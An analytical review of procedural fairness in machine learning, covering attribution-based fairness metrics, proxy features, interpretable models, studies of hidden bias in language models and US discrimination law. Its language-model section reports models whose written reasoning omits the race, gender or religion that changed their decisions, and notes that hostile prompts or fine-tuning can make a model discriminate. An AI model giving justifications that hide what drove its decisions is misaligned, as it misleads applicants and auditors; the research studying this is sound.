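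The choice of baseline can create a difference where the model makes none. In Popoola and Sheppard's example, an applicant earns 60 thousand and belongs to a group with an average income of 50. The counterpart earns 62 in a group that averages 55. Say the model gives everyone one point per thousand. If each person's baseline is their own group's average, income contributes 10 points for the first and 7 for the second, as if the model valued the lower income more. With 50 as the baseline for both, the contributions are 10 and 12, and the difference of 2 is the real difference in income. (The paper attributes the misleading gap of 3 entirely to the baselines. Strictly, it is the 5 points between the baselines minus the 2 points between the incomes.)

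Popoola and Sheppard therefore use one baseline for both people, the average of those who share the first person's group and true result. They treat each person's attributions as a vector and divide it by its length, so only the attributions' signs and relative sizes count. The score is half the distance between the two scaled vectors, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are exactly opposite. The researchers also trained networks to keep this score low, while applying the usual penalty for unequal error rates.

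### What the experiments found

They tested the methods on four datasets. German Credit describes 1,000 borrowers, and Adult contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, which models use to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. For both, the protected attribute was sex. The third dataset was 10,000 artificial cases, and the fourth was American mortgage applications from 2024, with race as the protected attribute. The table gives the average difference in reasoning, where lower is better, and the AUC:

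| Dataset | Ordinary training | Five outcome-fairness methods | Consistency training | AUC, ordinary and consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.735, 0.693 |
| Adult | 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.907, 0.876 |
| Artificial | 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.992, 0.996 |
| Mortgages | 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.998, 0.995 |

Training for fair outcomes never reduced the difference by much and sometimes doubled it. Consistency training reduced it sharply on three of the four datasets, with little loss of AUC. (The paper's text gives 0.26 for the mortgages, but its results table gives 0.16.) On German Credit, three of the outcome-fairness methods put about 90 per cent of people in regime B, compared with 68 per cent after ordinary training and 17 per cent after consistency training. The paper gives no threshold for what counts as different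 reasoning, so these percentages mean less than the scores.

Many of the "outcome-fair" models did not have fair outcomes. On German Credit, the five methods left gaps of 14 to 34 percentage points in true or false positive rates. The mortgage data are a better test, because one method left a gap of only half a percentage point there, and the difference in reasoning was still 0.36. But ordinary training did equally well on both measures, so the fairness method had changed almost nothing. An AUC of 0.998 is also suspiciously high for mortgage decisions. Mortgage records include fields, such as the interest rate, that lenders usually complete only for approved loans, and such a field may have revealed the decision.

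The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues sets separate pass marks for the groups without changing the underlying score, so it should hardly affect attributions for that score. On the artificial data, however, the difference in reasoning rose from 0.29 to 0.60, and the gap in error rates, which the method is designed to close, rose from 5 to 60 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that the researchers applied the method incorrectly.

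The paper's boldest claim is that consistent reasoning may be the more fundamental goal, and that fair outcomes follow from it. Its evidence is a network that the researchers trained on German Credit for accuracy and consistency only, with no penalty for unequal outcomes. The gap in error rates disappeared completely, and the F1 score was 0.8235. F1 combines precision, the share of approved applicants who are good risks, with recall, the share of good risks who are approved. In German Credit, 70 per cent of the borrowers are good risks, so a model that approves everybody has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1:

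F1 = 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.8235

Such a model also has no gap in error rates, since the true and false positive rates are 100 per cent for both groups. The network had almost certainly learned to approve everyone. This treats both groups alike, but it is no use to a lender and cannot show whether consistent reasoning leads to fair decisions.

### How a model that ignores the group can fail

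A larger problem is that a model can score badly on this measure even if it treats the groups the same. In the income example, a model with one weight for everybody still gave the two people attributions of 10 and 12, because their incomes differed. Dividing each list of attributions by its length removes this difference when income is the only feature, but usually not when there are more features.

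Suppose a model gives one point per thousand of income and one per thousand of savings, and does not use the applicant's group as an input. One applicant is 10 thousand above the baseline in both. The counterpart is 12 thousand above it in income and 5 thousand in savings. Their attributions are (10, 10) and (12, 5), which gives a difference score of 0.19, about what the specially trained network scored on German Credit.

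The score can be more extreme for people close to the baseline. Suppose two applicants are average in everything except income, where the baseline is 50 and they earn 51 and 49. Income contributes +1 for the first and −1 for the second. After each attribution is divided by its length, the two are exact opposites, and the score is 1, the highest possible. Popoola and Sheppard prove that the baseline cancels out when one attribution is subtracted from the other, but their score divides each attribution by its length first, and the lengths depend on the baseline.

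They acknowledge that a model which treats all groups identically can score above 0, but say that the quality of the matches limits how far above 0 it can be. In their experiments, the matching left out a lot of relevant information. For Adult, it used four financial features: capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours and occupation. A graduate and someone who left school at 16 can therefore be a good match, although the network also receives their education, which is useful for its prediction. For German Credit, the matching features do not include savings or credit history, which the dataset records. Two people with unrelated attributions would score about 0.7 on average, so a score of 0.56 could largely reflect loose matching.

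Because the matching is loose, the improvement may have another explanation. A network can satisfy the consistency penalty by ignoring features that the matching leaves out, such as education. That may be desirable if education is a proxy for sex, but the network would then have stopped using education altogether, rather than started using it in the same way for men and women.

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, which introduced Wang and colleagues' metric, shows how much the quality of matching can affect the score. The metric compares the attributions of 100 matched pairs and is near 1 when it detects no difference. Wang and colleagues built nine models that they regarded as fair, using features only weakly related to the protected attribute. Eight scored above 0.94, but the German Credit model scored 0.525. When they chose the pairs from all 1,000 borrowers instead of the 200 in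 the test set, the matches were closer and the same model scored 0.708. They recommend choosing pairs from at least 1,000 people.

Popoola and Sheppard do not report a control that also matches each person with the most similar person in their own group. This would show how much of the difference remains between people of the same sex or race. Only a larger difference across groups would suggest that the model treats the groups differently.

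Popoola and Sheppard's previous paper, *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), has a more serious version of the same problem. It explains each person's score twice, once against the average member of each group. For an applicant with an income of 60, baselines of 50 and 55 give attributions of 10 and 5, even though the applicant and the model are the same. With a linear model, any such difference comes from the group averages and the model's ordinary weights. The later paper's single baseline is meant to prevent this confusion.

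In the earlier paper, five models tested on COMPAS data on reoffending had the same gap in error rates, 0.023, but their differences in explanation ranged from 0.034 to 0.193. Across 140 training runs on four datasets, the gap in error rates accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in the explanation measure. Special training reduced that measure by about two thirds or more on every dataset, with almost no loss in F1.

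Two details cast doubt on these figures. The models reached an F1 score of 0.967 on COMPAS, while Wang and colleagues' networks predicted reoffending correctly only 68 per cent of the time, so the data probably contained a feature that revealed the answer. Also, the explanation difference without fairness training was 0.193 in the main comparison but 0.030 in a separate test on COMPAS.

### A bias set by hand

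In their follow-up study, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids most of these difficulties because it does not rely on attributions to reveal what the model does. They trained logistic regression models, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a probability, using only the protected attribute and features weakly related to it. They set the weight on the protected attribute by hand, trying 100 values for each of seven datasets.

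When the weight on the protected attribute was 0, the models did not use the attribute, but approval rates still differed because the data favoured one group. A weight in favour of the advantaged group widened the gap. As the weight moved in favour of the disadvantaged group, the gap shrank and then grew in the other direction. Near the point where the gap reversed, approval rates were nearly equal, but the models used sex or race directly. We know this without relying on an explanation method because the researchers chose the weight.

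They then used three established methods to train neural networks for demographic parity. Approval rates became much more equal, but the process metric stayed near 0 on most datasets. On COMPAS and on records of law students, where ordinary networks had scored 0.62 and 0.42, training for parity made the procedures unfair by this metric. The attributions showed that this happened because the networks now favoured the disadvantaged group, as the hand-set models did near the turning point. This is a different ground for the decision, even if someone who approves of the correction would not call it a hidden bias.

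The metric is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two sets of attributions came from the same distribution. A high value means that the test found no clear difference, which does not establish that the model's reasoning is the same for both groups. With more pairs, the test would detect smaller differences. Wang and colleagues tried between 10 and 500 pairs, chose 100 as their standard, and call a model unfair if the p-value is 0.05 or below.

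By that standard, they also found mismatches in models not trained for fairness. An ordinary network for Adult had an unfair process score of 0.012, but its average gap in true and false positive rates was 0.089, below the researchers' limit of 0.10 for fair outcomes. On COMPAS, the ordinary network's process looked fair, but its rates of positive predictions differed by 24 percentage points between groups.

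Another of their experiments supports relying on outcomes. The researchers removed group information from six datasets, randomly assigned people to two fictitious groups, and trained networks to treat the groups differently. The data contained no bias for the networks to offset, and the groups' approval rates differed by 21 to 47 percentage points. A biased procedure usually produces unequal rates unless it cancels an opposite bias in the data. Equal rates are therefore most likely to mislead when the groups differ in the data and someone has trained the model to equalize the rates.

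Wang and colleagues also trained networks directly for similar attributions. Across the seven datasets, the average process metric rose from 0.16 to 0.92, the average gap in approval rates fell from 19 to 12 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 84.4 to 83.5 per cent. On COMPAS, however, the gap grew from 24 to 26 points. Making a procedure fair by this metric can therefore reduce unequal outcomes but does not guarantee equal ones.

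### When other features take over

A network's grounds for its decisions can also change even if it doesn't use the protected attribute. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) studied how the influence of the remaining features changes when a developer removes that attribute or trains for equal results. They say a method induces discrimination if it changes the influence of features associated with the protected group.

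Their running example is a clerk who sets interest rates by salary and race. A developer trains a model on the clerk's decisions but leaves out race. If race has a correlation of r with a postcode score and none with salary, the model learns to subtract r times the postcode score from the interest rate. With r = 0.5, two applicants with the same salary might pay 7.5 per cent in a wealthy postcode and 8.5 per cent in a poor one, although the clerk never considered postcodes.

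Grabowicz and colleagues then tested established fairness methods on artificial data. In one scenario, the correct decision depended on only one feature, which had a correlation of 0.5 with group membership. The researchers gradually raised the correlation between a second, irrelevant feature and the group from 0 to 1. As it rose, models trained under a fairness constraint relied more on the irrelevant feature, because it let them offset the group difference while still using the relevant one. The hair rule worked the same way, so the effect does not depend on the two features chosen for that example.

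They repeated the tests on COMPAS, German Credit and Adult, with 30 random splits of the first two datasets and 10 of the third. To make the racial bias in COMPAS clearer, they removed 500 records of Black defendants who had not reoffended. Most of the fairness methods produced more equal rates than the researchers' own method. But these methods were less accurate, and they either used the protected attribute directly or changed the influence of at least one of the two features most closely related to it.

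Grabowicz and colleagues instead propose training a model with the protected attribute included, so that other features do not take over its role, and then averaging the model's output over all values of that attribute. In the interest-rate example, both applicants would pay 8 per cent, because the method preserves the influence of salary and removes that of postcode. The method does not aim for equal rates. They defend this partly by pointing out that the law allows unequal effects where a business has a sufficient reason for using a feature. This will not satisfy anyone who believes that a lender should correct for unequal salaries. The method also assumes that salary is a fair basis for the decision. If discrimination has lowered some people's salaries, they recommend correcting the salaries first.

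### What an attribution leaves out

Even with perfect matches, attributions only summarize how a model behaves, so two models can have the same attributions for a person but compute the score differently. For example, an applicant might have values of 4 and 2 on two features, with a baseline of 0 for both. One model multiplies the features, and the other adds the first to twice the second. Both give a score of 8, and integrated gradients assigns 4 points to each feature in both cases. But if the first value rises to 5, the first model's score rises to 10 and the second's to 9.

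Attribution methods can also disagree about the same model. Wang and colleagues mainly use SHAP, which averages how much each feature changes the output over every order in which the features could be revealed. Suppose a lender scores applicants by the higher of two credit ratings, and an applicant has ratings of 2 and 1, again with a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients gives the first rating 2 points and the second none, because the first is higher all along the line from the baseline to the applicant's ratings. SHAP gives them 1.5 and 0.5, because the second rating raises the score by 1 when it is revealed first. Both results are correct under their methods' definitions, so neither can be treated as the only true account of the model's reasons.

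Wang and colleagues partly answer this worry. They calculated their metric with SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method on logistic regression models from all nine datasets, and the results agreed almost perfectly. This is reassuring for simple models, but it may not hold for neural networks, because logistic regression is built on a weighted sum, which leaves little room for the methods' results to differ. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that another attribution method might give different results in their experiments.

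Popoola and Sheppard report in their survey that developers can also deliberately make explanations look innocent when the model discriminates.

Attributions also give an auditor no information that querying the model could not. SHAP needs only the model's answers to chosen inputs. Integrated gradients needs rates of change, which an auditor could estimate by submitting many slightly altered applications. Neither method could distinguish the lookup rule from the plain rule, since the two give every possible applicant the same answer. The bias these experiments call hidden does not show up in approval rates or error rates, but an auditor with unrestricted access to the model could find it with enough queries.

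### When different grounds are justified

Even if perfect measurements showed that a model weighs employment history heavily for one group and lightly for another, the model might still be right to do so. Suppose that in group A, 90 per cent of people with at least five years in their job repay, compared with 60 per cent of those with less. Many members of group B work in a seasonal industry where everyone changes jobs often, and 80 per cent repay however long they have been in their job. A lender that gives years in the job the same weight for everyone will reject reliable people in group B for having changed jobs recently, even though this doesn't predict whether they will repay.

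Popoola and Sheppard appeal to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. In this example, two applicants who have each spent two years in their jobs look alike on the form, but their chances of repaying are 60 and 80 per cent. Matching people by whether they repaid does not solve the problem, because two people who both repaid may have been very different risks beforehand. The lender also has to know that the pattern is real. If group B contains few past borrowers, the apparent difference may be due to chance, and if earlier lenders approved only its most exceptional members, their records may be a poor guide to new applicants.

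Separate weights can have a drawback even when they predict well. *MESD* (2026), a third paper by Popoola and Sheppard, extends this kind of measurement to combinations of protected attributes and points out that separate weights give people different incentives. If a lender rewards income in one group and penalises debt in another, members of the two groups learn different ways to get a loan. This is a reason to care about the difference before it changes anyone's result, but it has to be weighed against the harm to reliable borrowers whom a uniform rule would reject.

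Comparing attributions cannot settle whether a difference is justified. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports Xiang and Raji's objection that the machine-learning notion of procedural fairness is much narrower than the legal one. They want researchers to examine the system around an algorithm and how people use it, as well as the algorithm itself. In the seasonal-work example, that would include asking why the lender uses years in the job at all, and whether a rejected applicant can explain their work history to someone. Popoola and Sheppard also assert that regime B breaks American lending law, but that is a separate question.

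### Models simple enough to read

Some critics would avoid attributions altogether. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. Her example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which approximated the tool with a simpler model that depended on race. The approximation does not show that COMPAS itself depends on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

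Rudin also disputes that simple models must be less accurate. Researchers can often find a readable model that predicts about as well as a complicated one when the data are in tables with meaningful columns, such as credit and court records. One such model predicts rearrest from three short rules about age, sex and previous offences, and was about as accurate as COMPAS on Florida data. Its first rule predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, so anyone who objects to the use of sex can see it and challenge it.

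Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen make a related argument in the law review article *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). People ask for the reasons behind a decision, but post hoc methods give them an account produced afterwards, which need not contain the actual reasons. They conclude that such accounts cannot reliably guide people's plans or support judgements of blame. They accept that readable models are sometimes less accurate, particularly in medicine, but would rather have institutions choose openly between accuracy and readability than rely on explanations of opaque models. Lipton had similar worries about explanations that merely sound plausible.

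A defender of attributions can reply that these objections apply best to methods that build a second, simpler model to imitate the first, whereas integrated gradients works directly on the original model's score. In the experiments, researchers also use attributions to find differences they can then investigate, not to give applicants reasons for a decision. An imperfect indicator may be good enough for finding such differences.

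Wang and colleagues' method flagged sex and "relationship", which includes the values "husband" and "wife", in every run on the Adult dataset. They removed the flagged features from each of nine datasets and retrained the models. The process metric improved, gaps in outcomes generally narrowed, and average accuracy fell from 83.3 to 82.5 per cent. Retraining let them test whether the flagged features mattered instead of relying on the attributions alone.

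The reply is less persuasive when a readable model would suffice. A lender with 20 features can use a logistic regression that gives each feature a single weight. Unless someone adds terms that combine features, income has the same weight in every group, so this form of regime B cannot arise. Proxies can still be a problem. Grabowicz and colleagues used logistic regression throughout, and their models shifted weight to features associated with the protected group.

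## Do language models act on biases that their outputs and stated reasons hide?

A person can read the 20 weights of a small logistic regression, but nobody can read the billions of weights in a large language model, a neural network that produces text, the same way. Unlike a credit-scoring formula, though, a language model can write out reasons for its decisions. In the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton wrote that predictive models "are not capable of reasoning at all", but he was referring to supervised models. Such a model may label anything orange a basketball if the only orange objects in its training pictures are basketballs.

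The remark does not fit today's most capable models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) attributes many recent gains in performance to "thinking" models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. An auditor of such a model can compare its decision, its written reasoning and the internal computation behind both. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it describes the steps the model used to reach its answer. A thinking model's reasoning is more likely to be faithful than the game commentary Lipton criticised, because the same model produces the reasoning and the answer, and the answer depends partly on the reasoning already written. But the reasoning may omit things that affected the answer.

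### Passing one test and failing another

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 several standard bias tests, and it did well. When a text gave too little information to answer a question about people, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time.

They then adapted a psychological test of associations. The prompt lists words in random order, and the model must attach one of two groups to each. In one run, GPT-4 had to choose "boy" or "girl" for seven sciences and seven arts subjects. It chose "boy" for five of the sciences and "girl" for five of the arts. The score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts 1:

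5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

Bai and colleagues tested eight models and found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also asked the models to divide roles between two people. Given an invented married couple, Ben and Julia, GPT-4 tended to choose Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia to lead one on weddings. It also tended to recommend a white candidate for an executive job and a Black candidate for a secretary's job.

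These models date from 2023 and 2024, and written reasoning has since changed some of the results. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181 with reasoning switched on. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 0.413 and its reasoning model o3 averaged 0.130, though these are two different models rather than one model with reasoning switched on. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 showed no significant change.

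The word test is also harder to interpret because "black" and "white" are colours as well as races. According to *Aligned but Blind* (2025), language models link the colour black with negative ideas, and training that suppresses sensitive concepts can make a model worse at detecting bias. If a model does not recognise "black" as a reference to race, nothing prompts it to avoid the stereotype. If so, the bias comes from too little internal information about race rather than too much.

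A similar mismatch appeared in older models. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on tweets in African American English or standardised American English. In hypothetical trials where a defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of the others. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 22.8 per cent of the others. A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggested that training on human feedback had improved what the model wrote when asked directly about African Americans, but had not reduced the stereotypes that the dialect triggered.

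All of this is evidence of unfair outputs, such as giving Ben the management workshop or convicting a defendant. It doesn't show an unfair computation behind fair decisions. The experiments do show that a model can pass one test and fail another, as the gerrymandered lending model did, and that an auditor can discover this by asking different questions.

### Reasons that leave something out

By 2023, Turpin and colleagues, among others, had found that written reasoning can be unfaithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) surveys the research and describes one kind of test, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or rephrase it. If inserting a mistake into a step doesn't change the model's answer, the answer probably did not depend on that step.

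For decisions about people, researchers can instead change a fact about the person and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used language models to decide which job candidates to interview. They changed the names on 111 real résumés to signal race and gender, and added one of four warnings against discrimination to the instructions. In this simple test, the warnings kept the groups' interview rates nearly equal.

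They then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. With the same warnings in place, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For one model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The bias persisted when the researchers removed phrases about diversity from the description of the company, Meta.

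Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and a review by another model to check how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet justified their biased decisions, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason through reinforcement learning, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the demographic signal, but it never acknowledged race or gender in its reasoning.

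Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might affect decisions.
2. It rewrites many applications in two versions, one that emphasises a feature and one that plays it down or removes it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and a statistical test checks whether the changed decisions go mostly in one direction.
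4. Another model checks whether the reasoning behind the changed decisions cites the feature as a consideration.

They count a feature as an unmentioned bias if its effect is statistically significant and the reasoning cites it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. "Bias" here means any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In the hiring task, five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. These preferences were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points, and the models usually didn't cite gender or race. The study's method also found biases that nobody had specified beforehand, such as a preference for formally written loan applications in two of Google's Gemma models.

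In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. For one applicant, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's strengths in the other.

A changed decision does not prove that the reasoning left something out, because decisions can also change by chance or because of small differences in wording. An effect of 3.7 points across 2,500 applications is about 93 extra approvals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 applicants gained approval when the application mentioned a minority religion and 57 lost it. If chance accounts for 57 changes in each direction, 114 of the 207 changes had nothing to do with religion, and reasoning that didn't mention it in those cases left nothing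 out. But even if every citation of religion fell among the other 93 cases, the reasoning would have cited it in only about 28 per cent of them. Some of the omissions are therefore real, although no single case is enough to prove one.

The method also has weaknesses. About a third of the reported effects have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero, and the model that checked for citations agreed with human judges 84 per cent of the time. But when Arcuschin and colleagues used instructions to plant secret biases in a model, the method detected 85 per cent of them.

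Models differ in how much they disclose. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related feature in 6 per cent of ordinary responses, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5 per cent. A response that mentions race does not necessarily acknowledge that race influenced it, since Grok sometimes mentioned a demographic detail only to call it irrelevant.

It is less clear whether training a model to reason makes it more likely to state what affects its decisions. *Lie to Me* reports an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, but it used only exam questions with hints about the answer someone preferred. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a related model without reasoning training on the loan task, and found the same number of unmentioned biases in both. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the kind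 of task may matter. A hard math problem may force a model to work through the steps it writes down, but a model can easily write a plausible justification for rejecting a résumé, whatever caused the rejection.

Innocent-looking reasons are therefore weak evidence of a fair procedure, because biased models produce them too. These studies also give some support to behavioural testing, since comparing the models' decisions revealed biases that their written reasons omitted.

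### Looking inside the model

As a language model reads a loan application, each layer converts every piece of the text into a long list of numbers called an activation. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. For example, researchers could collect activations from thousands of applications, label each application by whether the applicant's name is more common among Black or white Americans, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe predicts accurately on new applications, the activations contain information about race.

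This does not show that the model uses race to decide. The name is in the application, so some trace of it probably remains inside the model, which may need the name to address a letter. The lookup rule also retrieved each applicant's group, but the group did not affect any decision. To find out whether the information affects the model's decisions, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the decisions change.

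Karvonen and Marks did this with four open models, whose weights anyone can download. They ran each model on invented scenarios about people from different groups and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that stands for race or gender. The midpoint between the averages along that direction is a number b. While the model reads a résumé, the researchers replace each activation v with

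v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If the two averages lie at 3 and 7 along the direction, the midpoint is 5. Activations at 6.5 and 3.5 both move to 5, and their components at right angles to the direction stay the same.

This editing reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all cases. It also worked when the résumé signalled race only by membership of a college's alumni network, even though the directions came from a different dataset. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

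These results are good evidence that the models' internal information about race and gender influenced their decisions, although a direction derived this way may also carry related information. But the decisions were already unequal before the editing, so the models were unfair in their outputs as well as internally. In settings where the models already treated the groups equally, the same editing changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. Race and gender probably had little effect there, unless changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

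### Equal decisions and a hidden signal

In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) come closest to the case that Lipton's argument needs. They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, with one suggesting a Black applicant and the other a white applicant. The model approved 27.13 per cent of applications with Black-associated names and 27.27 per cent of those with white-associated names.

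The decisions also matched within individual pairs, with only 22 exceptions. In 12 of those pairs, only the version with the white name was approved, and in the other 10, only the version with the Black name was. The margin of error on the gap is therefore only about 0.6 points.

Inside the model, however, the average difference between the activations for the two sets of applications grew from layer to layer, then almost vanished in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of this difference to the activations for 32 approved applications with white names, pushing them towards the pattern for Black names. In some middle layers, the strongest push turned almost all the approvals into rejections. Pushing the activations for applications with Black names the other way had little effect. They conclude that the model retains information about race that can change its decisions, even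 though its outputs are fair.

The strongest push was 40 times the average difference between an application with a white name and the same application with a Black name. When the researchers simply swapped the names, only 22 of 1,500 decisions changed. The experiment therefore shows that race can sway this model's decisions if someone amplifies it far beyond its normal strength, but not that it normally does. Tripathy and Buckmann accept that the unaltered model does not use race to decide.

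When they took the difference from one of the last layers and added it in a middle layer, 10 times the difference was enough to reverse every approval. But differences in late layers are much larger, so a smaller multiple doesn't necessarily add a smaller amount.

As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names associated with the same race, which reversed far fewer decisions. But these differences were also smaller, so the test would be more convincing if all the pushes were the same size. Pushing in the opposite direction had a weak effect, which is better evidence that the main result was not just general disruption.

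The pattern did not hold consistently in other models. In Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, the pushes worked best on applications with Black names. They did not reliably reverse Llama-3.1's decisions, because at the sensitive layers it often failed to produce one of the two permitted answers. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that hostile prompts or a little extra training could make Gemma reject more applicants with Black names, so the hidden signal is more worrying as a security risk than as a description of how the model normally decides.

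Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, examined a signal more closely related to the reasons for a decision. They subtracted a model's average activation for statements by novices from its average for statements by experts, which gave a direction that stands for expertise. They then had three small, older models decide on 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that signalled race and gender. The expertise signal differed between the groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. Moving the activations along the expertise direction did change the percentage of candidates hired:

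| Model | Towards novice | Unaltered | Towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

A person's group therefore appears to affect the expertise signal, and the signal can affect hiring. If both effects operated at normal strength, we would expect hiring rates to differ between groups. Either the effect was too small to detect with 111 résumés, or something else in the model offset it, and the experiment does not determine which. In Llama-3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the signal is unlikely to be a simple measure of how competent the model judged them to be.

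Fuentes and Mueller also measured the signal when users asked the models professional questions and mentioned their own race, gender or income. In Gemma-2 9B, expertise scores were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users, the reverse of the usual stereotype. The paper's text treats the differences by race as evidence of bias, but one of its captions reports no significant differences by race or gender.

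A model's internal associations can even be the opposite of its outputs. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) studied models that describe pictures. When a picture left the person's gender unclear, the models' internal associations for some occupations, such as babysitter, were female, but their descriptions were male. The internal associations can matter even if nobody reads the descriptions, because image search and hiring tools sometimes use a model's internal representations directly.

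### What would show the exact case

None of these studies shows an unaltered language model that uses group membership in its decisions and still gives groups equal outcomes. None tested a model newer than 2025, so their results may not hold for the latest models.

To show that a model acts on a bias its outputs hide, researchers would first need to find equal approval rates across groups on a realistic task, with enough applications to rule out a meaningful gap. They would then need to neutralise the model's information about the group, using a change no larger than the ordinary difference between groups, and find that individual decisions changed. Suppose a model approves 400 of 1,000 applicants from each group. After the researchers neutralise race, 60 approvals in group B become rejections and 60 rejections become approvals. The totals are still equal, but race had affected the decisions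 for 120 people. As a control, changes of the same size in directions unrelated to race should alter far fewer decisions.

An auditor might be able to detect this model without examining its internals. If race affects so many decisions, swapping the names on the applications should change many of them. Only an internal examination could detect a model in which one layer lowers the scores of applicants with Black names and a later layer raises them by the same amount. That model would resemble the lookup rule, because race would not change the decision for any applicant.

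However, the two stages might not cancel under a different prompt. With the lookup rule, the risk came from retraining, but a language model's behaviour can change as soon as an employer adds a paragraph about company culture to the prompt. Nobody can test every paragraph an employer might add, so internal evidence might help in a way that it can't with a short lending formula. Tripathy and Buckmann propose that auditors supplement tests of outputs with experiments on internal representations. To find out whether this would help, researchers could measure the internal differences in several models that pass a simple test, then check whether the models with the largest differences show the largest gaps in their outputs in realistic settings.

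## How does the law treat equal outcomes reached on forbidden grounds?

The American rulings closest to this question concern human employers. They interpret Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination at work because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Workers can bring two kinds of claim under it. A worker claiming disparate treatment argues that the employer intentionally treated them worse because of one of these attributes, though not necessarily out of hostility. A worker claiming disparate impact can challenge, without proving intent, a practice that applies to everyone but excludes one group much more often than another.

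The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had once confined Black workers to its labour department, and later required anyone who wanted to leave it to have a school diploma or pass two aptitude tests. The Court struck down these requirements because they held back far more Black workers than white ones and the company had not shown they were related to the work. The Court did not need to find that the company had adopted them to keep Black workers out.

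A disparate treatment claim depends on the ground of a decision, so an employer that rejects a woman because of her sex can be liable even if most of the people it hires are women. A disparate impact claim depends on the decision's effects and on whether the job justifies them. A minimum height rule can make an employer liable because it excludes more women than men, even if the employer never considered sex.

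### A fair total and an unfair exam

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) began with a written exam for state employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors. Four Black employees, who had already done the job provisionally for almost two years, failed it and could go no further. They sued, arguing that the exam excluded too many Black candidates and had nothing to do with the job. About a month before the trial, the state promoted some of those who had passed, using what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme:

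| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Won promotion | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |

Black candidates passed at 68 per cent of the white rate, and federal guidelines generally treat anything below 80 per cent as evidence of adverse impact. But Black candidates' promotion rate was about 170 per cent of the white rate, and the state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

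The Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority held that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete on job-related criteria, so promoting other Black candidates did not help the four who had failed. The state would have to show that the exam measured skills a supervisor needs.

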